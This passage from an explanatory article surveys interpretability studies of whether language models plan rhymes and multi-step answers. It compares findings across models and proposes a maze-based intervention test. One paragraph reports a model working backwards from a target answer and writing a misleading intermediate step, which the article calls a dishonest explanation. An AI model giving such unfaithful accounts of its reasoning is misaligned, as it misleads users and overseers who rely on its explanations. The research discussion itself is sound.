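| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words at the newline | The ending and earlier words change; planned words found in about half the poems |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Rhyme family at one position; whether the second line alone suggests the rhyme | Effects in all models, generally stronger in larger ones |
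| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Sound features at the end of the first line | The rhyme changes in larger models; little sign that earlier words prepare for it |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion | All activity at the newline | The rhyme changes only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for the rhyme word | No planning |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Features, then all activity, at the newline | Almost no effect on the rhyme |

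Much of the disagreement is about whether a plan has to contain a specific word, such as "night", or only the sound the line must end with, such as "-ight". Small models clearly represent the sound, since they couldn't rhyme without it. Only the Claude experiment gives good evidence that a model picks a particular word and then writes a whole line towards it. In Hanna and Ameisen's examples, such as "in the night", the model does the same over a short phrase.

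Size explains part of the pattern, but the model family matters too. Steering at the newline worked well in Gemma2 9B, while Llama-3.1-70B, almost eight times as large, made no measurable use of the newline. A negative result at the newline rules out a plan only at that position. The model could still store a plan at the last word of the first line or spread it over several positions. A tester would then have to distinguish the plan from the information that sets the rhyme.

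The result of an intervention also depends on the tools used. Six simpler methods failed to redirect rhymes in Jacopin's early work on Gemma 2 2B, but *What's the plan?* reports success with simple steering vectors in models of similar size. The open transcoders also have far fewer features than Anthropic's. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence against planning unless, like Jacopin's final test, it replaces everything at the position in question.

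None of this work settles what the strongest current models do. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, and the largest open model in these studies has 70 billion parameters.

### How far a rhyme resembles a route

Writing a line can be described as a planning problem. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the goal is a line that makes sense and rhymes. The transition function is trivial, because adding a token always produces the old text plus that token. But the model has to predict which endings will still be possible. After "an", for example, the next word can't correctly be "lawyer".

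The way Claude writes the couplet has several features of planning. The model represents two possible endings before it starts, favours one, and chooses earlier words that lead to it. But learned associations could explain the choice of earlier words. Phrases such as "like a" often come before the names of animals, so "rabbit" may promote "like a" without the model computing that the phrase will lead to "rabbit".

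The example with the dogs is slightly stronger evidence, because the right verb depends on the result of a subtraction, though a model may well have memorised sums that small. Lindsey and colleagues describe a more demanding case, in which a model that already had a target answer to a calculation worked backwards and wrote an intermediate value that would lead to it. For example, if the final step were to multiply by 5 and the target were 20, the model would have to write 4 first. To do this, it has to represent how the final step changes a number. That comes closer to using a model of consequences, even though the resulting explanation is dishonest.

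All of these examples involve very few steps. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) treats how far ahead a model looks and whether it is aware of alternative continuations as separate questions. "Rabbit" and "habit" are evidence that the model is aware of alternatives, but choosing between two endings doesn't show that it can follow either through a long series of dependent steps.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) addresses that problem with tasks in which a model can beat chance only by working out several steps internally. It cites earlier experiments in which networks learned to look many steps ahead when their training included easier problems with fewer steps, so the architecture doesn't seem to prevent such planning. It is less clear whether language models discover the method when nobody shows them the steps, because the networks in those experiments had special training.

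*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes conflicting findings about models that write out their reasoning. Some suggest that the written reasoning may only repeat a path the network has already worked out, while others suggest that the network is unlikely to work out a complete path in advance. For simple problems, the network's early activity may contain a rough idea of the answer.

A maze would test planning more directly than a couplet. Suppose an open model must give its route through the seven-room maze at once, without written reasoning. Before the model names the first room, the tester replaces its internal representation of the exit, room 7, with one for room 4. A model that plans should now begin with room 2. The tester then repeats the intervention on a map where room 4 connects to room 3 instead. If the model still begins with room 2, it has probably learned to associate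 room 2 with room 4. If it begins with room 3, its first move depends on both the destination and the map.
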